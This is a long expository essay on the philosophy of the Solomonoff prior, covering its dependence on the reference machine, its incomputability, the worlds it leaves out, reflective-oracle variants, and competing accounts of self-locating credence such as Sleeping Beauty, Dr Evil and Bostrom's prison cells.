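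Some people defend Python-like machines because the laws of physics seem fairly short in Python. Carlsmith objects that this uses evidence to choose a prior, when evidence is supposed to change the posterior. He admits the distinction is blurry. A reasoner who started with a very different machine would gradually give more weight to programs that begin with a Python interpreter, and might end up with much the same probabilities.

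That may justify using Python to describe the laws, because different laws predict different observations, but it doesn't justify using Python for the locator. A program can state the laws in Python and describe the observer's position in another language. If it prints the same data as a program written entirely in Python, no observation can favor one over the other.

How closely natural machines would need to agree also depends on the question. Agreement to within ten bits would be enough to compare two physical theories whose lengths differ by hundreds of bits. But it could leave the odds between two people in the same world undecided, since their locators might differ by only a few bits. Using a natural machine therefore seems more likely to settle the prior over worlds than the prior over positions.

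Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for a most natural machine, but he points out that they would have to go beyond universal reliability, which supports all universal machines equally. He suspects that they would really be arguments for particular inductive biases. The information vantage point that Ebtekar and colleagues propose openly includes such biases, since it builds in whatever the reasoner already has.

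### Averaging over all machines

Instead of choosing a machine, one could average the probabilities over all universal machines. There are infinitely many of them, so they can't all have equal weight. The average therefore requires a prior over machines, and choosing that prior seems to raise the same problem as choosing a machine.

Müller tries to derive the weights from the machines themselves. His contrived machine can emulate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to emulate the contrived one. This suggests that unnatural machines are hard to emulate, and that a random process of emulation would rarely reach them.

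Müller makes this precise with a random walk. It starts at any universal machine, which reads one random bit. That machine then processes the rest of its input as some machine would process its whole input, and the walk moves to that machine. The walk moves only to universal machines. If the probability of being at each machine settled to a fixed value wherever the walk started, those values could serve as the weights.

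Müller proves that no such probabilities exist. One can build an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which Mᵢ reads i bits. If all of them are zeros, the walk moves to an ordinary machine, and otherwise it moves to Mᵢ₊₁. The probability of staying on the chain for ever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning to it. Every universal machine can emulate every other, so the walk can reach this chain from any machine. In the long run, the probability that the walk is at any particular machine falls to zero.

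Some smaller sets of machines do give usable weights. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the set resets and behaves like one particular machine whenever a certain string appears in the input. But the weights depend on the choice of string and machine, and Müller shows that no set of this kind can be the unique natural one.

He gives another proof that explains the failure better. Any computable rule for renaming outputs, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s, turns each universal machine into another universal machine, and the renamed machines emulate one another exactly as the originals do. An average over all universal machines would therefore have to give a string and its renamed version the same probability. Other renaming rules can turn any string into infinitely many others, so infinitely many strings would share that probability, and it would have to be zero. The same obstacle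 rules out a uniform distribution over infinitely many rooms.

Müller illustrates renaming with a box of gas. One physicist might record the particles' positions first and then their velocities, while another records the velocities first. A computer can translate one record into the other, but the two strings can have different complexities. He concludes that the dependence on the machine cannot be eliminated.

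That goes further than his theorems, because somebody might have a good reason to prefer one way of recording the gas, though averaging couldn't supply it. Door numbers and hat ranks are likewise two ways of naming the same ten people, and an average that treats all names alike gives no reason to prefer either.

### Guessing what the prior would say

A more modest remedy is to keep the prior as the standard and make ordinary guesses about the probabilities it assigns. Carlsmith does this when he treats people within one finite world alike, which gives each of the ten people in the heads world a probability of about 1/10.

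This is sensible advice for the ten people, but it relies on the principle of indifference, which the Solomonoff prior was meant to replace. It also stops working in an infinite row of rooms.

It gives much less guidance about the coin. Suppose one suspects that the prior includes both separate locators for each person and a locator that picks a person at random. Let each separate locator have weight a, and let the random choice have a total weight of b in each world. Then

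P(heads) = (10a + b) / (100a + 2b)

If the random-choice instruction is as long as one separate locator, so that b = a, the probability of heads is about 11%. If the instruction is ten bits shorter, the probability is about 48%. A ten-bit difference in code length, which we can only guess at because the machine is unspecified, therefore moves the probability across nearly the whole range between SIA and SSA.

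Carlsmith compares guessing which locator is shortest with quickly estimating how much to trust a negative Covid test. The Covid estimate is a simplified version of the full Bayesian calculation, with the same structure. Guessing the shortest locator doesn't simplify Solomonoff's sum in this way, because it doesn't involve running or comparing any programs. He says the guess feels like making something up.

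Anyone unsure whether SIA or SSA is right can average the 10% from SIA with the 50% from SSA to get 30%. This doesn't require choosing a reference machine.

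## Incomputability and the hypotheses left out

Nobody can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, even with a fixed reference machine. Finding M(x) requires knowing which programs ever print x. A program that has printed nothing so far might print x after any delay, or it might run forever without printing it.

No general method can tell these cases apart. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for the closely related halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops. Suppose a program H could always predict this correctly. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs for ever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run for ever. H's prediction about D would be wrong either way, so H can't exist.

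The problem already arises for tiny programs. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, one commenter describes research on Turing machines with only six states. Whether some of them halt depends on hard unsolved problems in mathematics. Others halt after so many steps that the number could not be written out in ordinary notation within the physical universe.

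A single slow program can greatly change a prediction. Suppose the programs that have printed x0 so far have a total weight of 2⁻²⁰, and those that have printed x1 have a total of 2⁻²². The next bit then seems to have an 80% chance of being 0. If a 10-bit program that is still running eventually prints x1, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

A better algorithm would not help, because no computable method of prediction can eventually detect every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a short proof of this. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had required a universal method of prediction both to be computable and to detect every such pattern, in a 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction.

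Given any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we calculate the probability that the predictor assigns to a 1. If it is below 1/2, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. But the predictor never assigns the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so it incurs at least one bit of log loss at every step. A program that generates the sequence has no log loss, so after a million observations the predictor's regret relative to that program is at least a million bits.

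For example, the reasoner who was indifferent over the number of black balls drawn from an urn expects another black ball with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k black balls in n draws. This probability starts at 1/2, so the first ball in the sequence is white. It then falls to 1/3, so the second is black. It returns to 1/2, so the third is white, and falls to 2/5, so the fourth is black. The colours alternate for ever without the reasoner learning the pattern.

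Adding alternating sequences to this reasoner's hypotheses would improve its predictions, but the new predictor would still be computable, so it would fail on some other computable sequence. The Solomonoff prior's predictions converge to the correct ones on every computable sequence, so they can't be computable.

### How the problem returns

Levin's semimeasures, which can lose probability when a program stalls, avoid one version of this argument. To see how in a simpler case, suppose an algorithm could list all the programs that give an answer for every whole number, as f₁, f₂, f₃, .... The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also give an answer for every number, but it would differ from each fₙ at n, so the list would be incomplete. If the list can also include programs that never answer for some numbers, the contradiction disappears, because the program for g can be number i on the list as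 long as it never answers when its input is i.

Levin's list, too, includes the machines that stall, which is why an algorithm can approach M(x) from below. But a prediction is the ratio M(xb)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts rise as more programs print their output, so the estimate of the ratio can go up and down.

Sterkenburg proves that no algorithm can approach M's predictions from below. If one could, it would let us construct a computable sequence that M fails to learn. The sequence starts with 1s and continues until the improving lower estimate of the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is computable and M learns it. The sequence has a 0 at that point, then returns to 1s until the estimate exceeds 1/2 again, and so on. M therefore gives a probability above 1/2 to the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts its convergence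 on computable sequences.

An algorithm can still produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, but nobody can tell when they have settled. A forecaster has to stop at some point and announce a number. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the predictor is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, the forecasts can't be computed. A device that solved the halting problem wouldn't help, because the same proofs work for predictors that use it.

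Sterkenburg also asks why anyone who gives up on computability should keep Levin's construction. A simple mixture of all computable probability distributions is incomputable too, but it also converges and has no missing probability to explain.

### Two replies that conflict

Defenders of the prior usually treat its incomputability and its dependence on the reference machine as separate problems. They answer the first by saying that people can use computable approximations, for instance by stopping every program after a fixed time, and the second by saying that the predictions of different machines converge. Neth argues that they can't rely on both answers, because different approximations don't always converge.

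By Putnam's argument, an approximation that is a computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. For example, suppose one predictor gives every bit a probability of 1/2 and another starts with half its weight on an endless run of zeros. If the data are all zeros, the first always gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, while the second's probability for it approaches 1. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one distribution gives a positive probability to something to which another gives probability zero, the first must also give a positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

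The two approximations could come from different machines, or from the same machine with different ways of cutting the search short. Agreeing on a natural machine would therefore not guarantee convergence.

One could require every approximation to consider the same limited list of hypotheses. For example, the list might contain only predictors that need at most n² steps to predict the n-th bit. Any two mixtures that give positive weight to every predictor on the list will converge if one of them is correct. Neth replies that such proposals rule out some computable sequences in advance, whereas the prior was supposed to assume nothing beyond computability.

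Leaving out slow programs may matter little in everyday forecasting, since nobody has time to run them anyway. It is a much more serious problem in cosmology, because a program that simulates a whole universe before printing an observer's data would probably exceed any practical time limit. The dilemma matters little for questions about one's position, since convergence doesn't help to choose between places that look the same.

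Neth also considers a defender who says their real prior is the incomputable one and the approximations are only tools for reporting probabilities. Neth doubts that anyone can have such a prior. It seems plausible that a physical reasoner can represent and act on only a computable prior.

### Approximating an ideal

Solomonoff called the prior a kind of "gold standard" for induction. People can judge their methods against an ideal even if they can't follow it exactly. For a fixed machine, running more programs for longer brings the estimate of M(x) closer to the true value, so it makes sense to call one approximation better than another.

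Sterkenburg replies that the advice to approximate the prior rules nothing out. For any computable method, one can design a universal machine that emulates only that method within some chosen limits on program length and running time. Someone who always forecasts rain, for example, is approximating the Solomonoff prior on such a machine. Excluding these machines would require an account of which machines are natural, and nobody has yet given one.

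Carlsmith objected that people can use a simplified version of the calculation for ordinary Bayesian estimates, but have none for guessing which locator is shortest. A partial search wouldn't provide one, because running every program of up to 30 bits for one second each would take about 68 years on one computer, and even Hutter's lower guess for the length of our laws of physics was 16,000 bits. The ideal might still help people who design prediction methods, since they can test a method on data, but someone trying to work out which of several identical rooms they are in has no such test.

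### Worlds that no program can generate

The prior also leaves out every world that a computer couldn't simulate. Suppose an alien offers us a box and claims that it can always determine correctly whether a program halts. No computable world could contain such a box, so the prior gives the claim a probability of zero, and no number of correct answers can change that. Most people would consider the claim very unlikely but not impossible.

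The prior would nevertheless predict the box's answers well. Someone who knows how many of the first billion programs halt can find out which ones do by running them all until that many have stopped. The rest will never halt. The number takes about 30 bits to write. A program made up of that number and a fixed amount of code can print all billion answers, and M's total loss on them can't exceed the program's length. A Solomonoff reasoner would come to expect correct answers while giving no weight to the hypothesis that the box always gives them.

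Dai asks in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* whether Solomonoff induction might be good enough in practice even if the beliefs it produces are wrong. In this example it probably is good enough for prediction. But someone who wants to know how the world is built may have to compare a computable theory with an incomputable one that predicts the same observations, and the prior gives all the weight to the computable theory before any observations are made.

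Weighting descriptions in a richer language than computer programs could include more worlds, but Dai's own version of the alien example is meant to show that some would still be left out. He supposes a prior based on second-order logic, which can make general statements about properties and sets as well as about individual things. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. A device that recognised every true sentence of this logic would therefore have no finite description in it, and the new prior would give the alien's claim a probability of zero as well.

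One commenter objected that the device is impossible, so zero is the right probability. If it could answer every question about the universe, one could ask whether it will answer "no" to that same question, and no answer would be correct. Dai replied that his device judges only sentences of the logic, and that describing a universe containing it takes a richer language. This seems right, since a halting box also doesn't have to answer questions about programs that use it.

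The commenter then proposed a device that the logic can describe, which approves a sentence if it is true within every set. Dai pointed out that this device could give different answers from his own. If no set is large enough to satisfy all the axioms of set theory, the sentence "these axioms are false" is true within every set but false of the whole universe of sets. The commenter doubted that assumption, and they didn't settle the question.

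Someone else suggested that if such a device turned up, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it can do. That would be sensible after the discovery, but a prior should give the discovery some probability beforehand. Others would ignore incomputable physics because we could do nothing useful in such a world, though the halting box seems to be a counterexample. Carlsmith prefers to use the Solomonoff prior only for the share of one's credence that goes to computable worlds. This is more cautious, but the prior then can't determine how large that share should be.

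### The Berry paradox

Dai's second argument uses the Berry paradox. The phrase "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words" seems to describe that number in eleven. Dai takes any probability distribution P and considers the smallest whole number x that P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high. Such an x must exist, because infinitely many numbers can't all have probabilities above a fixed threshold. Dai argues that a universal prior shouldn't give x such a tiny probability, since x has a short description, and that P therefore isn't universal.

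A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* objected that Solomonoff induction doesn't count this as a description, because nobody can use it to compute x. If a 1,000-bit program could find x, the prior would give x a probability of at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, far above the threshold. Dai agreed that the prior is consistent, but asked how we could rule out incomputable physics that would let somebody find x and show it to us. Another commenter noted that x has a short description only if P does, so the argument doesn't apply to a sufficiently long and complicated distribution.

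The argument shows that no precisely stated prior can give substantial weight to everything people can describe, if their descriptions may mention the prior itself. Every concise alternative to the Solomonoff prior has the same limitation, so this is a weak reason to reject that prior in particular and a better reason to doubt that any formula captures everything people would be willing to consider.

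### Predictors inside the world

The prior also leaves out worlds that contain anyone who uses it, since no program can simulate such a reasoner. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, consider this a fundamental flaw, because real environments can contain predictors as powerful as the reasoner. In one of their examples, the environment queries a predictor and then outputs whichever bit the predictor assigned the lower probability.

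One approach replaces ordinary programs with programs that can use random bits and query a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle. Each question consists of a program, an input and a probability threshold. The oracle answers "yes" if the program's probability of outputting 1 on that input is above the threshold and "no" if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

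The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer "yes" and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer "no" and the program would always output 1. So the probability must be exactly 1/2, with the oracle answering "yes" half the time.

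A Solomonoff predictor with access to the oracle can therefore consider worlds that contain the same predictor. Fallenstein and colleagues show that its predictions converge to the true probabilities in any world that these programs can generate. In the contrary environment, it settles on a probability of 1/2. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) applies the same idea to several agents learning about one another. If they all use a particular randomised strategy, they eventually come close to an equilibrium in which none could gain much by acting differently.

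In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) shows that such a predictor can also learn rules that cover only part of the data. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. The ordinary Solomonoff prior can fail to learn this rule, although the rescaled version learns it. Kusum compares the reflective predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's own probabilities on odd bits. The oracle makes this a legitimate hypothesis, so dominance limits the predictor's regret against it. The two have the same loss on the odd bits and the hypothesis has none on the even bits, so the predictor's total loss on the even bits is at most the length of the rule plus a constant.

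Kusum proves similar results for rules that involve chance. Proving them for the ordinary prior remains an open problem. These results also help with worlds that are only partly computable, because a reasoner can learn the regular part without a hypothesis about the rest. Fallenstein and colleagues point out, however, that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Real predictors that reason about one another have to be uncertain about mathematical facts they lack the time to work out.

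The main gain for self-location is that reasoners can now consider worlds that contain them. If a world contains two identical reflective predictors, a program that outputs one predictor's data still needs a locator. Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads still depends on whether the shortest locators point to separate awakenings or pick one at random.

The oracle introduces another arbitrary choice. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The oracle would be consistent whether it always answered "yes" or always answered "no".

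The same can happen with copies. Suppose an experimenter will make a million copies of a sleeping person only if that person will wake up thinking they are probably a copy. The original and any copies wake in identical rooms and have equally long locators. Someone who wakes up expecting to be a copy is reasonable, since there are a million copies, and someone who expects to be the original is correct, since there are none. The reflective predictor's expectation can depend on the choice of oracle.

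## Whether a principled theory of priors exists

Anyone who applies the Solomonoff prior has to choose a reference machine, and perhaps also an oracle or a way to cut the search short, with no evidence to guide the choice. Whether that is a serious defect depends on what a prior is supposed to do, which people disagreed about long before Solomonoff.

### One right prior

*Dawid on probabilities* (2006), a blog post about a philosophy reading group, describes objective Bayesians as people who think there is an objectively correct degree of belief relative to specific background knowledge. Solomonoff's followers extend this to a reasoner with no background knowledge.

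Rathmanner and Hutter support the extension by comparing induction with deduction. A mathematician derives theorems from axioms with rules of logic, and a Bayesian derives posteriors from a prior with Bayes' rule. Nearly all of mathematics can be formalized in one system of axioms, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, and they think the Solomonoff prior plays the same role for induction. People accept set theory without a proof of its axioms, so perhaps they shouldn't demand a proof of the prior either.

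The comparison is fair, but it also supports the other side. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory leaves some questions open, such as whether there is an infinite size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Mathematicians can settle them by adding axioms, but different axioms give different answers. Bayesians are in a similar position when evidence is thin. Also, a theorem establishes only what follows if the axioms are true, and subjectivists say much the same about posteriors and priors.

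An older attempt to single out one prior is Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of a set of probabilities is the log loss that someone who holds them expects, so it measures how uncertain they are. Jaynes's rule is to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit what one knows. If you know only that a die has six faces, the rule gives each face 1/6. If you also know that its long-run average is 4.5 instead of 3.5, each face gets about 1.45 times the probability of the one before, from 5% for a 1 to 35% for a 6. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, notes that the principle of indifference is a special case of Jaynes's rule, which one can read as showing that indifference minimises bias.

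The rule still needs a list of outcomes. If the list for an ordinary die is "1" and "not 1", the rule gives 1 a probability of 1/2. Adlam's main example is a needle dropped on a wooden floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long. If every angle is equally likely, the chance that the needle lies across a crack is 2/π, or about 64%. If instead every distance the needle can span across the boards is equally likely, the chance is 50%. People who drop the needle without aiming will find that 64% is right, but they learn this from how they drop it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objects that such methods always rest on assumptions that may not fit the physical situation, so they can't yield predictions before experience.

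The rule also does badly in two cases where the Solomonoff prior does well. For a thousand draws from an urn, entropy is highest when all sequences of colours are equally likely, and a reasoner with that prior learns nothing about the last draw from seeing 999 black balls. For an infinite row of rooms, entropy has no maximum, because spreading the probability further along the row can always raise it. If you knew that the average room number was 10, the rule would give room k a probability of (1/10)(9/10)^(k−1), but the rule can't supply that average.

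Solomonoff's version of objectivism improves on Jaynes's, but it shares the weakness that someone must first choose how to describe the possibilities.

### Coherence and nothing more

Sterkenburg describes a "Bayesian establishment view" that goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rationality requires people to have coherent credences and to update them by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't require any particular starting credences.

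The usual argument for coherence uses bets. Someone who is 60% confident of rain and also 60% confident of no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Only one ticket will pay out, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. An unusual prior doesn't expose someone to a guaranteed loss like this, as long as their credences obey the probability axioms.

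The philosopher Colin Howson treats a prior as a statement of one's inductive assumptions. On his view, these assumptions suit some circumstances and not others, and no argument can justify them absolutely. The no-free-lunch theorems support him, and so does the history of attempts to find such a justification, in which critics have repeatedly found an assumption in the choice of variables or of machine. Sterkenburg's advice to examine the biases of whatever method one uses also fits this view. Subjectivists disagree on some points, however. According to Sterkenburg, Howson doesn't count updating by Bayes' rule as a core principle, and another critic doubts that a justification conditional on one's assumptions succeeds at all.

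An obvious objection to subjectivism is that it allows too much. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) imagines a man who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. The man might be perfectly coherent, but Matolcsi doesn't want to treat his belief like a preference for vanilla ice cream, because the belief seems wrong in some important sense.

A subjectivist can point out to the man that he has looked into thousands of rooms without finding Bigfoot, so his prior must have treated this room as different from all the others, which he may not want to defend. If he does defend it, the subjectivist can only reply that hardly anyone shares his assumptions. An objectivist can't refute him either without an account of which machines are natural. The objectivist can reply that "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot next door" is a longer program than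 the laws alone, but Matolcsi points out that this program is short on a machine with Bigfoot built into its language.

Bostrom takes a position in between. According to Reducing Suffering, he thinks the choice of reference class may always be partly subjective, as the choice of a prior is, but that some choices are clearly less defensible than others. Most people probably believe something close to this. This view handles the Bigfoot case, but it doesn't much help someone choose between two locators that differ by ten bits when neither looks indefensible.

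### Doing as well as any available method

Another approach is to show that a method will do well if any method does, rather than prove that it will succeed. Sterkenburg traces this idea to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose "straight rule" predicts that an event will keep happening as often as it has so far. The rule's predictions will converge to the event's limiting frequency if there is one, and if there isn't, no other rule could find it either.

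Sterkenburg says that Reichenbach's argument was not convincing in the end. One difficulty is that a rule that predicts 99% for the first million observations, and follows the straight rule after that, converges to the same limits as the straight rule. The argument therefore doesn't favour either rule for tomorrow's prediction.

Gerhard Schurz, whose idea of accessibility Ebtekar and colleagues built on, sets the more useful goal of finding a method that predicts about as well as any method we could actually use. One way to do this is to pool the available methods and weight each by how well it has predicted so far. If N methods start with equal weights, the pool's total log loss exceeds that of the best method by at most log₂ N bits. For 1,024 methods, that is ten bits. This follows from the regret bound, which holds for any data and any number of predictions. However, Sterkenburg warns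 that the pool is not guaranteed to converge on the correct predictions, even if one of its members does.

This seems to be the best available answer to a sceptic about induction. If all the methods are bad, the pool will be bad too, but then no better method was available. But it leaves the starting weights unexplained. Equal weights would rely on the principle of indifference again, and they are impossible for an infinite pool. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with infinite pools by weighting programs from an information vantage point, which raises the question of how the information got there.

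Dai discusses a version of that question in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). One could say that people never start from total ignorance, because evolution built useful information into their genes. Dai replies that if we can trust such information, evolution must have worked roughly like Bayesian updating. Evolution would then have had its own prior, which would have to represent total ignorance. Someone who accepts Schurz's approach can decline to go back that far, because they are deciding what to do with the information they already have and don't claim to justify having it.

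However, the approach depends on track records. Inmates who never leave their cells have no record of earlier guesses about their cell numbers, so every method of guessing is tied and the pool keeps its starting weights.

### No right answer about where one is

Adlam argues that in such cases there is nothing to get right. She contrasts them with more ordinary uncertainty about one's position, such as wondering what time it is after waking without an alarm. In each possible world you woke at only one time, so the different times belong to different worlds. A biological process determined when you woke, and your credences should reflect how that process works.

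Adlam calls uncertainty about who one is "pure" when all the candidates exist in one world and have the same experiences. In a case from Adam Elga, a man who believes he is the villain Dr Evil gets a credible message that an exact duplicate of Dr Evil now exists. There are physical facts about both Dr Evil and the duplicate, but no process put this man into one body rather than the other, so there are no chances for his credences to match.

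Most people would still say 50%, just as they say that Bostrom's inmates should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. Bostrom argued that with any other shared credence, the inmates would collectively lose money to a clever outsider. Adlam asks why a selfish inmate should care about that. The inmates all reason alike, so none can adopt a policy that favours only themselves, but they can still disagree with Bostrom about what the policy should achieve. Suppose that they want to maximise

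G = Σ cᵢ Wᵢ

where Wᵢ is what person i wins and cᵢ is how much person i's winnings count. The best policy is then the one that suits someone whose credence in being person i is cᵢ divided by the sum of all the c's. Equal c's give Bostrom's 90%. Once the inmates have chosen the c's, they have nothing left to discover, because the credences follow immediately.

Adlam adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert to show that unequal c's can make sense. Someone makes five copies of a sleeping person, destroys the original, and assigns the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. For a year, each unconscious copy gets food in proportion to its number. When they wake, before they can notice their size, they all bet on their own number. If every copy's winnings count equally, they should bet on 1, because two of the five have that number. If winnings count in proportion to body mass, they should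 bet on 10. Few people would care about mass, but the same reasoning applies to Boltzmann brains. A brain that lasts a moment can't spend its winnings, so a bettor might reasonably ignore such brains and always bet on being an ordinary person.

Judging credences by their accuracy instead of by betting winnings doesn't settle which credence is right. In the prison example, the average log loss over all hundred inmates is lowest if each assigns 90% credence to "blue". But that average counts every inmate once, and other weightings lead to other credences. Adlam argues that one has to say for whom a credence is supposed to be accurate, and that the answer already determines the credence.

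Repetition does not provide a neutral test of a credence. In the earlier example where an experimenter copies people every night, nearly everyone ends up remembering about as many mornings in room 1 as in room 2. But saying "nearly everyone" means counting each person equally, and whether to do that is the question in dispute.

The philosopher David Builes defends equal weights because none of the usual reasons for favouring one possibility over another applies here. Adlam replies that balanced reasons mean something for a fair die because the die could have been weighted, which would have given us reason to favour one face. In a pure case, no reason could ever favour one position, however one divides up the possibilities, so equal weight per person has no better support than equal weight per kilogram. Builes also points out that if you are confident of being the first of two identical people,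 the other is equally confident, and one of you is misled. Adlam replies that this is troubling only if one already assumes that there is a uniquely rational credence.

If Adlam is right, assigning 75% to room 1, as the Solomonoff prior does, is neither more irrational nor more correct than assigning 50%. This somewhat weakens Carlsmith's complaint about unequal weights, but it also means that people can't use the prior to find out where they are.

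The argument is persuasive about Dr Evil, but applying it everywhere has consequences that are hard to accept. In a vast universe, Dorr and Arntzenius's measurement of 34.31 favours one theory only because "I got 34.31" is less likely on the other, and that comparison requires credences about which observer one is. Adlam accepts that her view may undermine some reasoning about multiverses and other vast worlds. Someone who is sure that the measurement is good evidence could conclude instead that her argument is flawed.

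### Location as part of the theory

Some cosmologists have tried to keep such evidence without assuming that all positions deserve equal weight. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki hold that typicality, the assumption that we are like a random member of some set of observers, is one of many possible assumptions about where we are. One can test each assumption together with a theory of the universe.

Suppose a theory predicts that 10% of observers will measure "red" and the rest "blue". The theory gives red a probability of 10% if we assume that we are typical observers, and 100% if we assume that we are among those who measure red. A red result therefore multiplies the odds of the second assumption against the first by ten. If such assumptions didn't start with a lower prior probability, people could rescue almost any theory by choosing a convenient position for themselves.

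The Solomonoff prior guards against this by treating a world and a locator as a single hypothesis, which gets less weight the longer their combined description is. If the special assumption takes four more bits to state than typicality does, it starts with 1/16 of the weight, and a tenfold gain isn't enough to put it ahead. But testing can't compare assumptions that differ only in how they divide probability between identical cells.

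*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) rejects Hartle and Srednicki's approach. It recommends that you make predictions as if you were chosen at random from all the "observer-instants" (observers at one time) that share your subjective state, which is everything you believe about yourself and your surroundings, true or not. This avoids having to decide whether Neanderthals belong in the reference class.

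The recommendation can give different people different answers. In an example from Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin, half of all civilizations are large and half are small, and each has exactly one astronomer. Nobody knows the size of their own civilization. An astronomer should think it equally likely to be large or small, but an ordinary citizen should expect to live in a large one, because most citizens do.

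Many theories allow several possible universes, each with its own probability. Azhar and colleagues would multiply each universe's probability by the number of observer-instants it contains in the relevant subjective state. This method gives the same answers as SIA.

They give two main reasons for assuming typicality. The first is that without it, observations could hardly ever rule out a theory. This reason is weaker than it looks, since observations can also rule out theories under a prior that penalises special positions. The second is that assuming typicality maximises the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions. This is a good reason for anyone who wants as many observers as possible to be right, but that aim already counts every observer equally.

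Adlam anticipates a defence like this, in which science aims at descriptions that work for some chosen set of people. She thinks the conclusions should then state whom they are for. For example, "you are probably in a simulation" should become "if you care equally about all the copies of yourself, you should give a high credence to being in a simulation".

Azhar and colleagues also set aside the problem of defining proportions when everything happens infinitely often. Their rule applies directly only to large finite universes. They expect that once someone solves that problem, the rule will extend to infinite universes, where the Solomonoff prior seemed most useful.

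### Weights as degrees of care

If self-locating credences behave so much like values, one could decide they are values. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four accounts of the weights a prior gives to possible worlds. On the first, only one world is real and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. On the second, all are real and the weights are beliefs about which one we are in. On the third, some worlds are more real than others and the weights measure how real each one is. On the fourth, all are real and the weights measure how much one cares about what happens in each.

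Dai thinks every account involves something arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet anyone who examined a Solomonoff prior could infer something about the machine used to define it, and it is hard to see where that information came from. He leans towards the fourth account because he finds arbitrariness acceptable in values but not in beliefs.

The account has some mathematical support. To evaluate an action, decision theorists multiply the weight of each world by the value of the action's result there, then add up the products. A world with weight 0.2 and value 10 contributes as much as one with weight 0.1 and value 20. Moving a factor from the weights to the values therefore changes no decisions, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person's priorities come from the weights or the values.

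Scott Garrabrant goes further and denies that some worlds exist more than others. He prepares for simple futures because he cares about worlds in proportion to their simplicity. He makes much the same choices as someone who believes in the Solomonoff prior.

A commenter on Dai's post asked why, in that case, he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes his way. Dai answered that people can't simply choose what they care about. He asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if a watertight argument convinced him that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai suggested, perhaps he already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter thought this was a good point, but he recalled that wishful thinking had failed when he tried it as a younger man, and he expected it to keep failing. That expectation is hard to express in terms of care alone, because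 it is a prediction about what will happen to him.

Matolcsi shows how far values can affect apparent credences. Each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she chooses between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate with probability p. The value of p at which she doesn't mind which she gets is supposed to be her credence in heads. If eating two identical chocolates and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, the answer is 1/3. If the second chocolate adds nothing, she wants only to maximise her chance of getting at least one, so

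½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²) = ½

which gives p ≈ 0.382. Matolcsi considers this an unnatural way for probabilities to work.

In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi adopts the care account but rejects Garrabrant's preference for simplicity. He thinks people find a simplicity prior appealing because they have already seen how well simple laws of physics work, so presenting that prior as a starting point is cheating. He gives simple worlds only about 0.1% of his care and spreads the rest over worlds that are dramatic, beautiful, just and so on.

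This sounds as if it would lead to very strange behaviour, but Matolcsi argues that it mostly doesn't. What he sees looks like a world with simple laws, and in such surroundings he can directly affect the worlds he values for their simplicity. To affect dramatic worlds from here, he would need some odd story in which a dramatic world contains a region that looks simple. He gives such stories a weight of 0.1% and divides it by four because they are contrived. The comparison is then roughly

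0.001 for simple worlds against 0.999 × 0.001 × ¼ ≈ 0.00025 for all the others

so the others have about 20% of the influence on his decisions. He lowers this to about 1%, partly because he has so little idea what would help in those worlds. He admits that the numbers are made up.

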